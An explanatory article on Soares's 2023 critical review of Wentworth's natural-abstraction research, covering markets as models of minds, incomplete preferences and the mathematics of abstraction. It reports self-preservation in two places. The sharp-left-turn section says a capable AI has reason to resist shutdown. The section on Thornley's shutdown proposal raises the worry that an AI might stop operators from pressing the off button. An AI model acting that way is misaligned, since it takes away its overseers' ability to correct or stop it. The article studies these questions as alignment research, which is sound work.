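# Nate Soares's 2023 review of John Wentworth's natural-abstractions research

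## Wentworth's research program and why Soares reviewed it

On 28 March 2023 Nate Soares published *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, which was critical of the work. Both men work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with making smarter-than-human AI go well. Wentworth was an independent researcher with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He was trying to show, with mathematics where possible, that different minds, human and artificial, end up with roughly the same concepts. Soares had hoped for such a result himself, and in the review he explained why he thought Wentworth was further from it than Wentworth suggested.

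### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary of a system that keeps some information about it and discards the rest. One of his examples is a gear in a gearbox. The gear consists of a vast number of moving atoms, but predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do requires only one number from it, the angle of rotation. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Wentworth and his host Daniel Filan estimated that about six numbers give the position of a water bottle containing roughly a mole of particles, with a few more for the lid.

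The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world is full of such cases and that many kinds of mind will find the same ones. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth broke it into three parts. "Abstractability" means that, for most physical systems, the information about the system that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. "Human-compatibility" means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. "Convergence" means that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth treated the first two as questions for experiment and hoped to prove theorems about convergence. He had not got to them by 2022. When Filan asked which agents would share the abstractions, he said his mathematics did not yet address the question.

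Some of Wentworth's evidence comes from babies, who can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. He estimates that there are about 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images into apples and everything else. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit of information, so a learner with no prior expectations would need around 2^1,000,000 labelled images to identify the right rule. Babies must therefore start with a strong bias towards certain kinds of concept. Natural abstractions would explain this bias, but so would the fact that babies and their parents have the same kind of brain, and the counting argument is consistent with both explanations.

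Wentworth hopes that the way minds come about will lead them to natural abstractions. He expects that evolution and machine training tend to find solutions that keep working after small changes to the system's parameters or data, and such solutions should favour natural abstractions. He doesn't think good performance alone forces a mind to use natural concepts, because a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and behave perfectly while its insides looked like noise.

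### What Wentworth planned to do with it

People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the quantum fields they are made of. To serve human values, an AI therefore needs something in its thinking that corresponds to "tree" and "person", and its designers need a way to find it. If the hypothesis is true, such a correspondence exists and can be stated exactly.

Wentworth set out his larger strategy in *The Plan* (2021). Researchers would first clear up their basic confusions about agency, meaning what it is for a thing to have goals and a picture of the world. They would then build an AI that correctly learns human values and optimizes for them, which he calls ambitious value learning. He gave this better than even odds of working in time, although his median guess for the arrival of AGI (AI with general abilities like a human's) was only 10 to 15 years. He thought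 alignment researchers did not yet know which questions to ask, and that until they did, steady engineering would help no more than extending a glider's range would help it reach the moon.

Wentworth's plan put abstraction first because many of the other questions seemed to depend on it. He wanted to be able to determine whether a bacterium or a trained neural network contains an agent, and what that agent wants. But physics does not define a boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Wentworth argued on AXRP that this boundary is itself an abstraction, and he expected progress on understanding agency to remain slow without a general account of where such boundaries come from.

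The hypothesis also needed testing, but in 2021 nobody had the tools to do it. Wentworth proposed to start by running a fairly detailed low-level simulation of something realistic. He would compute a summary of the information about each part that reaches distant parts, then check whether the summary was small and recognizable to a person. Next, he would train learning systems on the same simulated world and check whether they had learned those summaries. The end product would be a "thermometer" for abstractions, an algorithm that could take any environment and return its concepts in a standard format.

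In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, about four months before Soares's review, Wentworth reported that he still lacked the efficient algorithms he had hoped to have by mid-2022. He and Jeffery Andrade had tried to compute the abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, and basically failed, though a more limited calculation on an image-generating network had gone well. He was still a little more optimistic because the theory had advanced faster than he expected. He had also loosened his goal, making human values one of several candidate targets. Another was corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it. He wanted to find out which of these targets an AI's own concepts could express. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes the same approach, which is to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's concepts reliably, look among them for a good target, and direct the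 AI's internal search at it.

### Particle 57

Soares explained the appeal of Wentworth's research with the example of a box of ideal gas that obeys classical mechanics. Suppose the particles are numbered and the task is to predict the velocity of particle 57 after a long time. Someone who knew every particle's exact starting position and velocity, and had enough computing power, could calculate the answer. With less exact knowledge, the prediction quickly becomes unreliable, because each collision magnifies any existing error.

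Heninger (2023) analysed a much simpler system, a pinball bouncing among disks. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold at each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown roughly 244 million times, from a ten-billionth of a metre to a couple of centimetres, which is as large as the disks. A gas has far more particles, and they collide often.

In *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, Wentworth explains what happens to the lost information. An observer who measures a position to ten digits knows nothing about the eleventh, and as time passes the large-scale behaviour of the gas comes to depend on later and later digits. The observer's initial knowledge becomes knowledge about early and late digits in combination. Similarly, someone who hears that two secretly flipped coins landed the same way up learns something about the pair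 but nothing about either coin alone. Wentworth adds that nearly all functions of many inputs are this sensitive to missing information. If a randomly chosen function turns a million bits into one, someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits can predict the output hardly better than by guessing.

Energy, however, is conserved, meaning that collisions pass it from particle to particle without changing the total, so uncertainty about the total does not grow. The best remaining forecast for particle 57 is the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for velocities in a gas that has settled down. It makes the probability density of a velocity v proportional to exp(−mv²/2kT), where m is the particle's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. For an ideal gas of simple particles, the average energy per particle is (3/2)kT, so the average energy determines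 T and therefore the whole distribution. The formula uses no other detail of the starting conditions.

A physics student gets better at predicting particle 57 until she arrives at this distribution, and then she can't improve further. According to Soares, a superintelligence can't either, unless it can simulate the gas's entire history, because there is no further quantity, such as "double-energy", for a slightly cleverer mind to discover. So even a superintelligence has to use energy, or something equivalent, to make this prediction well.

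Soares offered the argument as a sketch. He had not seen theorems written from quite this angle, though he thought somebody technically inclined could probably prove some. The argument also depends on the long wait, because over a short interval better measurements do improve predictions, and a superintelligence might then describe the gas in terms that no human uses.

Trees and windows are much messier than energy, and nobody expects a formula that sums up everything useful to know about a tree. But Soares was encouraged that the distributions of statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles, remain useful even though the universe has not reached equilibrium. He thought the idea of a concept that every good predictor needs might also apply outside the ideal case, in a weaker form that covers "tree" and "window". He called this a wild hope, and he had arrived at it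 independently at MIRI some years earlier.

When Soares worked on the idea himself, he mainly wanted to arrange an AI's training so that it would form concepts people recognize. He credited Wentworth with seeing that understanding natural concepts might also let people recognize the ones already present inside an AI, and so make its thinking less alien. It might also help them tell the concept they care about from a similar one. Soares's original aim required knowing how training produces natural concepts, but to recognize them people would need to know what they look like once a mind has them.

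### The hard bits

Soares had already assessed Wentworth's plan in July 2022, by a different test. He believed that almost nobody was working on what he calls the hard bits of alignment, the central technical difficulties that any viable plan must face. He calls the main one the sharp left turn. He expects that some AI's abilities will eventually generalize far beyond its training, well enough to master physics or bioengineering, but that its good behaviour will not generalize with them.

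Soares's analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which led them to pass on their genes. When their descendants became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, but kept the same appetites and invented condoms. Soares thinks that training an AI will go the same way, because many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately and so push it towards competence, while nothing comparably strong pushes its goals towards those of its makers. In his example, a company trains its system across many games to let the operators switch it off. This training stops working after the turn, because a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on.

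Soares said he was stating this position more than arguing for it, and some other researchers did not accept it. Richard Ngo, whose views he went on to discuss, gave it a credence of perhaps 20 percent.

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares then discussed a series of research plans through invented conversations with the people behind them. He warned that the imaginary speakers were not the real people and that he had probably misunderstood some of the proposals. His imaginary Wentworth suspects that concepts have a common format, which is a fairly objective fact about the world, and that mastering this format would let people understand an AGI's concepts and perhaps select the ones it should optimize for. Soares replied with unusual warmth, "This does seem to me like it's trying to attack the actual problem!"

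Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, asked why Eric Drexler's proposal for a restricted language between AI components did not earn the same credit. Soares replied that Drexler hoped to avoid ever using an AI that had taken the sharp left turn, while Wentworth assumed such an AI and was looking for a way to identify its concepts that would still work after its picture of the world had changed. Soares considered this the first step towards aiming an AI at anything in particular. He still thought Wentworth's guess was wrong, at least the part about objective concepts making an alien mind intelligible, and said his doubts were on his list of things to write up.

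The invented conversation ends with a joke at Wentworth's expense, in which the imaginary Wentworth confesses that he now spends most of his time on a descriptive account of human values and only dabbles in the problem Soares cares about. The real Wentworth denied this, saying he had never spent much time on such an account and was mostly working on how minds come to represent abstractions and how those representations match structures in the world.

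Soares asked in this 2022 post whether a plan faces the hard bits, while in the 2023 review he examined technical results and asked whether they support what Wentworth said about them. Roughly, he thought the program aimed at the right problem but had weak theorems.

### How the review came about

Soares did much of the work for the review in 2022. He and Wentworth arranged to share a cross-country flight, which airline mishaps stretched to about 36 hours, and by his own account Soares pestered him the whole way. They also argued at length online. Soares wanted to reduce Wentworth's ideas to examples small enough that any mistake would be visible, as he had done with a claim about markets as models of intelligence. He never managed this with natural abstractions, and he gave up on the fuller version after the draft had sat for most of a year.

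Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions* (2023), in which they set out the program's main claims, wrote formal proofs of several of its results and criticized its progress. Twelve days later, Soares published what he had of his own review. He called their piece better overall and more thorough, but thought his still added a few points, above all the account of the hope that he and Wentworth shared.

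The delay affects how much the criticism shows about Wentworth's views in 2023. In the discussion under *A rough and incomplete review*, Soares noted that the conversations were more than a year old and that Wentworth might have changed since. Wentworth replied that, in hindsight, his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a local peak when they talked, but he doubted that this explained all of their disagreement.

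Soares said he felt a mix of hope, disappointment and exasperation. Whenever he looked closely at the technical ideas, he found them "oversold and underwhelming", and he thought the theorems did not support the claims Wentworth made for them in plain English. He was also less confident than Wentworth that shared concepts would yield a usable account of human values. But he credited Wentworth with good intuitions, a vision for solving the whole problem and a willingness to suppose that everybody else had missed something obvious. He thought good intuitions were harder to acquire than caution about one's own results, and on balance he was enthusiastic about the research's direction.

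## Whether a market is a better model of a mind than a single agent

Near the start of the review, Soares discussed Wentworth's claim that a market is a better model of an intelligent system than a single agent is. "Agent" here means a utility maximizer. Its choices can be described as if each outcome had a number, called a utility, and the agent always took the option with the highest utility, or the highest average utility when chance is involved.

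The usual argument for describing capable minds as utility maximizers is that anything else wastes resources. Suppose a man prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. His preferences form a cycle, so a trader can charge him a penny for each swap. After three swaps he has what he started with and is three pennies poorer, and the trader can repeat the process. This scheme, called a money pump, can't work on a utility maximizer, because utility can't rise with every swap and end up where it started. But some systems that can't be money-pumped are not utility maximizers, and Wentworth thought markets were among them.

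### A committee of vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth imagined someone who won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom one for a pepperoni one. His preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options he neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a test for telling incomplete preferences from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be just as torn when the egg comes with a dollar, and no assignment of utilities to the egg and the album can reproduce that.

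The pizza eater behaves like a committee of two, one member wanting pepperoni and the other mushrooms, where either can veto a change. Wentworth argued that whenever the options are finite in number and the preferences contain no cycle, some committee of utility maximizers with vetoes has exactly those preferences. A market is a real example, since traders accept only deals that leave them no worse off. The deals a market accepts also depend on who owns what, which can't be inferred from the prices, and economists have long known that a market may have no "representative agent", a single agent whose utility function matches the market's behaviour.

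Evolution and competition weed out systems that lose resources, but Wentworth saw no reason why they should weed out this kind of dependence on history. He therefore expected committees to describe many real systems, including people, better than single maximizers do. In 2019 he said that such a committee wastes nothing. By the time he argued with Soares, he claimed that committees avoid preference cycles but pass up certain gains, and that this distinguishes them from agents.

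### Alice, Bob and two baskets

Soares's example has a market of two people and an outsider who offers them first one basket and then another.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First basket | −$1 | +$3 |
| Second basket | +$3 | −$1 |
| Both baskets | +$2 | +$2 |
| Neither basket | $0 | $0 |

Alice vetoes the first basket and Bob vetoes the second, so both stay at $0 even though each could have had $2. Soares accepted the arithmetic but denied that capable people would behave like this.

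The simplest solution is a side payment. If Bob pays Alice x dollars to let the first basket through, she nets x − 1 dollars and he nets 3 − x. Any payment between $1 and $3 leaves both better off, and a payment of $2 gives them a dollar each. Alice can pay Bob in the same way for the second basket. They don't need to know that a second basket is coming, because each bargain benefits them both on its own.

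If Alice and Bob can't pay each other, they can sign a contract before they know whom the offer will favor, promising to accept whichever basket arrives. At even odds, each expects to gain ½ × $3 − ½ × $1 = $1. Soares added that very good reasoners would not need the contract. Under logical decision theory, an agent chooses as though it were deciding for every agent that reasons the same way. Alice therefore accepts a basket that costs her $1, because the same reasoning leads Bob to accept one that costs him $1.

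### What the longer dialogue adds

Soares also wrote up the argument as a stylized dialogue. It combines part of a public debate between Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, with a conversation between Wentworth and Soares the following morning. Soares supplied the wording and the concrete examples.

The dialogue distinguishes two standards that people often conflate when they talk about "coherent" agents. A system is weakly efficient if nobody can pump resources out of it. It is strongly efficient if it also never passes up a guaranteed gain. For instance, someone who refuses to trade a mushroom for a pepper should be willing to trade a pepper for two mushrooms, because refusing both trades would mean passing up a net gain of one mushroom. Soares conceded that he had sometimes conflated them. Wentworth argued that competition enforces only weak efficiency.

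A market in peppers and mushrooms is meant to show how the strong standard fails. Alice's utility is log₁₀(p) + log₁₀₀(m), where p and m are the peppers and mushrooms she owns, so peppers carry twice the weight of mushrooms. Bob's weights are reversed. The going price is three peppers per mushroom, and an outsider offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. According to the dialogue, the deal goes through if Alice owns nearly everything and fails if Bob does.

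Soares mistakenly gave each trader the ratio of peppers to mushrooms that suits the other. At the going price, Alice is content with six peppers per mushroom and Bob with one and a half. With the ratios corrected, both would reject the offer, because it pays less than the going price. The example works with a larger offer. If Alice is the rich trader, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she will sell half her mushrooms for anything above about 49,700 peppers. If Bob is the rich trader, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he wants more than 90,000 peppers for half of his. An offer of 60,000 therefore succeeds in the first market and fails in the second, although the going price is the same in both.

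Soares replied that this looks inconsistent only if one counts the market's total peppers and mushrooms, since a market can reasonably treat a gain for Alice differently from a gain for Bob. Wentworth then fell back on cases like the two baskets, where the market misses a possible gain even when one tracks who gets what, and said it was a theorem that groups of agents are not agents. Soares answered that the theorem holds only for agents who decide badly. Wentworth objected that one cannot simply add two people's utilities, because each person's scale is arbitrary. Soares agreed and said that the members would also need some shared idea of a fair split.

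Wentworth partly changed his mind during the conversation. Soares called this rare and to Wentworth's credit, though getting the point across had taken a while. When Soares later asked about the write-up, Wentworth said it did not importantly misrepresent his views. But he still held that many real systems avoid money pumps and yet miss available gains. For example, a pancreas and a thalamus won't start trading cellular fuel just because someone has shown that both would gain. Wentworth bet that this describes most humans better than a utility function does. Soares readily granted the point about existing systems but didn't think it mattered much for alignment, whereas Wentworth hoped to learn things from bacteria and markets that would carry over to people and AI.

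### When the contract works

The scope of Soares's objection depends on how often real groups can use his remedies. If Alice puts her chance of being favored at q, the contract is worth 3q − (1 − q), or 4q − 1 dollars, to her, and the same formula applies to Bob. Each will sign if they put their own chance above one in four. They needn't agree on the odds, and if both are optimists, the contract looks even better to them. But if each believes the other has an 80 percent chance of being favored, each expects to lose 20 cents, and no payment at signing can persuade both.

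Even if Alice and Bob agree on the odds, the contract can fail when those odds are lopsided. If both think that Bob has a 90 percent chance of being favored, Alice expects to lose 60 cents and Bob expects to gain $2.60. She will sign only if he pays her something up front, so the contract again needs a side payment. Risk aversion can also prevent a deal. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth accepts the even-odds contract only if she starts with more than $1.50.

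Commitment is the more serious difficulty. Once the first basket has arrived, Alice gains a dollar by breaking her word. If she still has her veto, and has no court, reputation or future dealings with Bob to worry about, an ordinary self-interested Alice will use the veto, and Bob can foresee this. Logical decision theory would solve the problem, but only if both people reason that way and each knows that the other does. So Soares's argument refutes the general claim that groups of capable agents pass up certain gains, but it is much weaker against a claim about organs, or about markets full of strangers.

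### From two people to one mind

In June 2023, three months after the review, Wentworth and David Lorell published *Why Not Subagents?*, which used this line of thought to argue against Wentworth's own 2019 post. They argued that an agent with incomplete preferences will play dominated strategies, meaning that another available plan would have left it better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. The members of an inner committee would do better to trade with one another until the committee acted as if its preferences were complete. Wentworth later said that a mind with no literal members should commit in advance to the same behaviour, though he had never worked through the mathematics of that step.

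*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) casts doubt on this step with the example of Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks but often cannot rank a gain in one against a loss in the other. She has no preference for or against giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles. Suppose a coin flip decides which swap she gets. On average she gains one marble and one matchstick, so a committee with one member for each good would vote unanimously for the flip, just as Alice and Bob sign their contract. But Alice signs because she might win $3, whereas Mira prefers neither possible result to what she already has, so it is hard to say why she would want the gamble.

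Lederman at first found it obvious that she need not want the gamble, but he then showed that she must, given two modest assumptions. The first is that she values gambles involving only marbles, or only matchsticks, at their average. The second is Independence, a standard axiom which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes which of them is better. A person with incomplete preferences must therefore either want the gamble or reject one of these assumptions. Modelling her as a committee of utility maximizers implies that she must want the gamble, but doesn't explain why.

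The dispute has practical consequences for Thornley's proposal in *The shutdown problem* (2024) to train AI agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they stay useful without resisting shutdown. The proposal may not work if capable agents always complete their preferences.

Thornley had already answered the standard money-pump argument against incomplete preferences. In that argument, an agent holds A, which it prefers to a slightly worse version, A−, and it cannot rank B against either. It may swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off than it started. Its preferences permit each swap but never require one, so it can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley argued that an agent can follow this policy without ever acting against its preferences if it knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead.

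Sami Petersen turned this into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), a direct reply to Wentworth and Lorell. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans, discards any that is worse than another available plan, and chooses freely among the rest, except that it cannot pick anything an earlier comparison ruled out. He proved that an agent following the rule neither accepts sure losses nor forgoes sure gains, and he extended the result to decisions under uncertainty. He argued that Wentworth and Lorell had assumed an agent that looks only one step ahead and leaves its current position only for something it strictly prefers.

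Alice and Bob, as a group, cannot rank accepting only the first basket against accepting neither, so a group that looks one step ahead refuses both baskets. A group that compares whole plans sees that accepting both, which gives each of them $2, is better for everyone than accepting neither, so it rules out refusing twice. Soares was right that a capable group that sees both offers coming will not pass up that money. But the group is still not a utility maximizer, because it cannot rank accepting both baskets against accepting only the first, which gives Bob $3.

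Wentworth was not persuaded that this would help with shutdown. In the comments on Petersen's post, he objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. An AI might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop its operators from pressing it. He said that safety depends on how the agent behaves, and that it is little comfort that the agent could have picked a different plan.

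Petersen replied that one choice reveals very little about preferences. Suppose an agent choosing among A, B and A+, an improved version of A, is willing to take either A+ or B. If it were indifferent between those two, it would have to take B+ when offered A+, B and B+, an improved version of B. An agent with incomplete preferences may still take A+. Petersen also proved that when unforeseen options turn up, the rule can force some choices between options the agent cannot rank, but never all of them. Thornley's proposal places further requirements on the agent that are meant to stop it from interfering with the button, and Petersen had not yet worked out formally how an agent would behave under both those requirements and his own rule. Wentworth said his view now depended on whether such an agent could keep declining to spend resources on influencing the button in either direction, without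 anyone limiting its abilities or simplifying its surroundings.

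## Two theorems and a world with finitely many windows

After the claim about markets, Soares turned to the mathematics of natural abstraction, which starts from the box of gas. Energy is the one quantity that still helps to predict particle 57, and it is conserved. This suggests defining the concepts that every good predictor needs as the conserved quantities.

Taken literally, the definition excludes nearly everything people talk about, since the laws of physics do not conserve a window, or its width or tint. Soares credited Wentworth with a way to loosen it. To forecast a few gas particles, one only needs to be able to infer the average energy from the rest of the gas, as people do when they let a few particles bump against a thermometer. The total energy need not be strictly conserved. The part being forecast must also be small compared with the whole. If two dice add up to 5, the first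 can't be a six, but the average of 2.5 alone wouldn't rule that out. With two thousand dice that add up to 5,000, the average is practically all that helps in guessing the first one.

One can infer many properties of a window from its surroundings. Someone who forgot everything about one window could still make a good guess at its size, tint and texture by looking at others. On this proposal, an object's natural abstractions are whatever one could reconstruct about it, at least roughly, after forgetting it.

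Soares found the idea interesting but suspected it was circular, because to learn about a window from other windows one must already know which things are windows. He wasn't sure whether this was fatal. Wentworth's gear example avoids the problem. Its variables are small patches of metal, which one can pick out without the concept of rotation, and each patch shows how fast the whole gear turns.

### Redrawing one variable at a time

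Wentworth made the idea precise in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022). His procedure starts with many variables that have a known joint probability distribution, and a value for each. It picks one variable at random, discards its value, draws a new value that fits the others, and repeats this many times. If the variables are people's genomes, a redrawn genome will match the others wherever they all agree, and where 10 percent of them carry a mutation, it will have about a 10 percent chance of carrying it. The process erases one person's peculiarities but preserves what many genomes have in common.

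Let F(X) stand for everything about the variables that no single redraw can change. The resampling theorem, in the version Soares examined, concerns an infinite collection of variables. Choose any endless list of them without repeats, and any quantity f(X) with finite entropy, meaning roughly that a finite number of bits is enough on average to specify it. Then

MI( f(X) ; the list from its kth member onwards | F(X) ) → 0 as k → ∞.

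MI is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the vertical bar means "given". So for someone who knows F(X), variables far enough down the list add almost no information about f(X). To see why, suppose a fact can be worked out from the list no matter how far down one starts reading. That fact can't depend on any particular variable, so redrawing any one variable doesn't change it, and it is already part of F(X).

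Wentworth presented this as an upgrade of a result from *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), which he named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Each player hears only the previous player, so the information that the nth message carries about the original can fall but never rise. Because it can't fall below zero, it must approach some limit, and close to that limit each further step loses very little. Over an endless chain, the only information that survives is information that comes to be passed on almost perfectly. In physics, the "messages" might be successive layers of air around a toaster, or the states of a gas at successive moments. Wentworth argued that the surviving information must lie in constraints that tie each layer to the next, such as conservation of energy.

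These constraints may hold only in the limit. In one of his examples, someone cuts two strings to match the length of an original, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on, discarding the old strings every time. No string is an exact copy, but the errors average out better as the number of strings grows, so the average length changes less from one generation to the next. If every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ, the average ends up with an error of variance σ²(½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = σ², the same as from measuring the original string once.

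The Telephone theorem gives a different summary for each way of dividing the world into layers. The resampling theorem replaces them all with a single summary, F(X).

### Ten copies or a billion

Soares wanted to try the theorem on small examples. His first counterexample used a list that repeated one variable forever, and Wentworth answered that the list must not repeat. The theorem therefore needs infinitely many variables. Soares then constructed an infinite example in which the mutual information was not the limit of its values in larger and larger finite versions. Wentworth pointed out a sign error but agreed. Soares asked how he could then learn anything about windows from the theorem, given that "There are only finitely many windows!"

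He left his examples as an exercise for the reader. This one is not his, but it shows the difficulty. Suppose a fair coin is flipped out of sight, and each variable is a copy of the result, independently correct 90 percent of the time. With infinitely many copies, 90 percent match the coin, so together they reveal it with certainty. Redrawing one copy, or a thousand, does not change that proportion. The coin's value therefore survives resampling. It also accounts for all the information the copies share, because someone who knows how the coin landed cannot use one copy to better predict another.

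With finitely many copies, every pattern of heads and tails is possible, and a series of redraws can turn any pattern into any other. A quantity that no redraw can change must then be the same for every pattern. Only constants qualify, and knowing a constant explains nothing. Yet the copies still share information. Two of them agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so their mutual information is

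1 + 0.82 log₂ 0.82 + 0.18 log₂ 0.18 ≈ 0.32 bits.

The figure is the same for ten copies as for a billion, but with infinitely many copies it drops to zero given F(X). The finite-entropy condition does not prevent this, because f(X) can be a single copy, with an entropy of one bit. One commenter on the review had hoped that the condition would make the infinity harmless.

The obvious repair is to require only that quantities be almost conserved. With 101 copies, the majority verdict is not strictly conserved, but overturning it takes more than 10²³ redraws on average, and two copies have almost no information in common beyond it. Wentworth had this kind of quantity in mind. He wrote in his post that when a finite model allows every combination of values, resampling eventually destroys all information about the starting point, but that this often takes exponentially longer as the number of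 variables grows. In his example of n measurements of a stick, the average drifts by about σ√(T/n) after T rounds of redrawing, where σ is the typical error of one measurement. The average hardly moves if n is much larger than T, but loses all connection with its starting value if T is much larger than n. The result therefore depends on whether the variables or the rounds go to infinity first. Wentworth said he would mostly ignore such subtleties and hope that a mathematician would clean them up.

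Wentworth said he was aiming for a physicist's level of rigor. Soares had no objection to that in general, since physicists often use equations that work well in finite approximations and ignore complaints that a series diverges at infinity. But Wentworth's theorem worked at infinity and had no interesting consequences for any finite case. Soares didn't doubt that it was true, and he thought something like it could probably be repaired, as Wentworth later tried to do with natural latents. The hidden-coin example is easy to repair because anyone can guess that the majority is what to keep. For a window, a useful theorem would have to determine how long a property must last and how much it may leave unexplained.

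### The missing summary

Soares also could not see how a repaired theorem would lead back to concepts like "tree". Wentworth referred him to a second result, the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem (gKPD), which concerns sufficient statistics. These are summaries that keep all the information in the data about an unknown quantity. Cook (2020) points out in *Sufficient statistic paradox* that for coin flips, the number of flips and the number of heads are enough. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, any particular sequence of n flips with h heads has probability θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ, so the order gives no further information about θ.

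A summary of two numbers is enough here however long the sequence gets. Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, describes a whole class of distributions with this property, which includes the binomial distribution of coin flips and the normal distribution. Their general form is

P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp( f(θ) · Σ g(xᵢ) ) · Π h(xᵢ).

The data and the unknown quantity affect each other only through the sum Σ g(xᵢ), which is the summary. The distribution for the gas also has this form, with energy in the exponent. The original theorem, from the 1930s, proves the converse, that under certain technical conditions, which *KPD is a weak obstruction* outlines, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic that stays small as the data accumulate.

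That theorem applies to independent data from a single distribution. In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021), Wentworth dropped both requirements and assumed only that each variable interacts directly with a few others. If D numbers are enough to summarize the data, all but a few of the variables must fit the exponential form. There are at most D exceptions when the variables are independent, and fewer than k²D when each has at most k near neighbors. In a circuit of simple logic gates, k is 6, so a ten-number summary allows fewer than 360 exceptions, even among a million variables. Wentworth concluded that most abstractions should mostly take the exponential form. A program could then store an abstraction as a short list of features, which is much easier to handle than an arbitrary probability distribution.

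Soares never finished his account of this theorem, so he published part of a chat log in which he and Wentworth discussed it. They needed to distinguish Θ from G. Θ is the information that makes distant parts of a system independent, such as the rotation of the gear. G is a small summary of the observed data that keeps all the data's information about Θ. For the gear, G estimates the rotation from the motions of the atoms in one patch. In a survey of people's heights, G is the mean and variance of the answers.

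Wentworth thought everything depended on Θ being small. He expected the exponential form to follow if little information survives over long distances, and with it an efficient way to summarize local observations. Soares disagreed because the theorem also requires a small G, and he thought assuming this was akin to assuming the conclusion. He already knew that the world is full of such summaries, and wanted to know why, and how to find them. Wentworth accepted the point, called it a "great big gap in the current theorems", and admitted that he kept forgetting to distinguish Θ from G.

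The Cauchy distribution shows that this gap exists. Its density is 1/(π(1 + (x − θ)²)), a bell-like curve with very heavy tails and one unknown number, its center θ. Independent measurements from it have only θ in common, so Θ is a single number, but no small G exists. After n measurements, the likelihood of each value of θ is proportional to 1/Π(1 + (xᵢ − θ)²). The denominator is a polynomial in θ whose complex roots determine every xᵢ, so a sufficient summary can discard only the order of the measurements. Averaging doesn't help, because the average of a thousand Cauchy measurements has the same distribution as a single one.

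The example is less damaging if approximate summaries are allowed. With plenty of Cauchy data, a good estimate of θ and its margin of error contain nearly everything worth knowing. Wentworth expected his proofs to extend to approximations, but they would still assume that an approximate summary exists, which is a strong assumption. Cook reports that the statistician Persi Diaconis saw a paradox in the original theorem, because exponential families are a restricted class and modern statistics deals with far richer ones.

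Wentworth also tried to derive the exponential form from resampling. In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, he announced a "satisfying proof" and said he would next build algorithms on it. By March 2023 he had told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof was wrong and that he thought the statement itself was 80 percent likely to be false. The proof relied on the claim that variables that interact only with their neighbors still do so after resampling, and his argument for this had failed. His published sketch of the resampling theorem used the same step, although the short argument given earlier does not need it.

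In August 2022, Wentworth had used the same figure to estimate how much of the theory was finished, writing that the core theory of natural abstractions was "80% nailed down". When a reader asked which articles covered the finished part, his list included his arguments for the exponential form. Seven months later, he thought that part was probably false.

### What Wentworth said the theorems showed

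Soares objected both to Wentworth's results and to how Wentworth described them. His example was a sentence in *The Telephone Theorem* saying that Wentworth's theorems show what human abstractions are, namely estimates of constraints that become exact in the limit. Soares took this to mean that Wentworth could trace the sentence back to the mathematics, but he looked for the connection and could not find it. He considered a more charitable reading, that Wentworth held certain beliefs, had some suggestive mathematics, and did not expect the mathematics to prove them. Wentworth saw this reading in a draft and rejected it. Soares asked him to be more careful in future, because researchers rely on one another's accounts of what a theorem establishes.

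Chan, Lang and Jenner used the same theorem as a case study in an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023). They pointed out that the surviving summary is just the probability distribution of the original message given the nth one. The theorem sets no limit on the summary's size. For example, a line of perfect photocopiers satisfies the theorem, and the summary it passes on is the whole document. Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to think that distant parts of a system interact only through a "relatively low-dimensional summary". Chan, Lang and Jenner said this was false, as far as they could tell.

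Wentworth had gone further in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, where he called abstractability, the first part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, "now basically proven", provided that his proofs held up. He added that he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary, even though abstractability is the claim that the summary is small.

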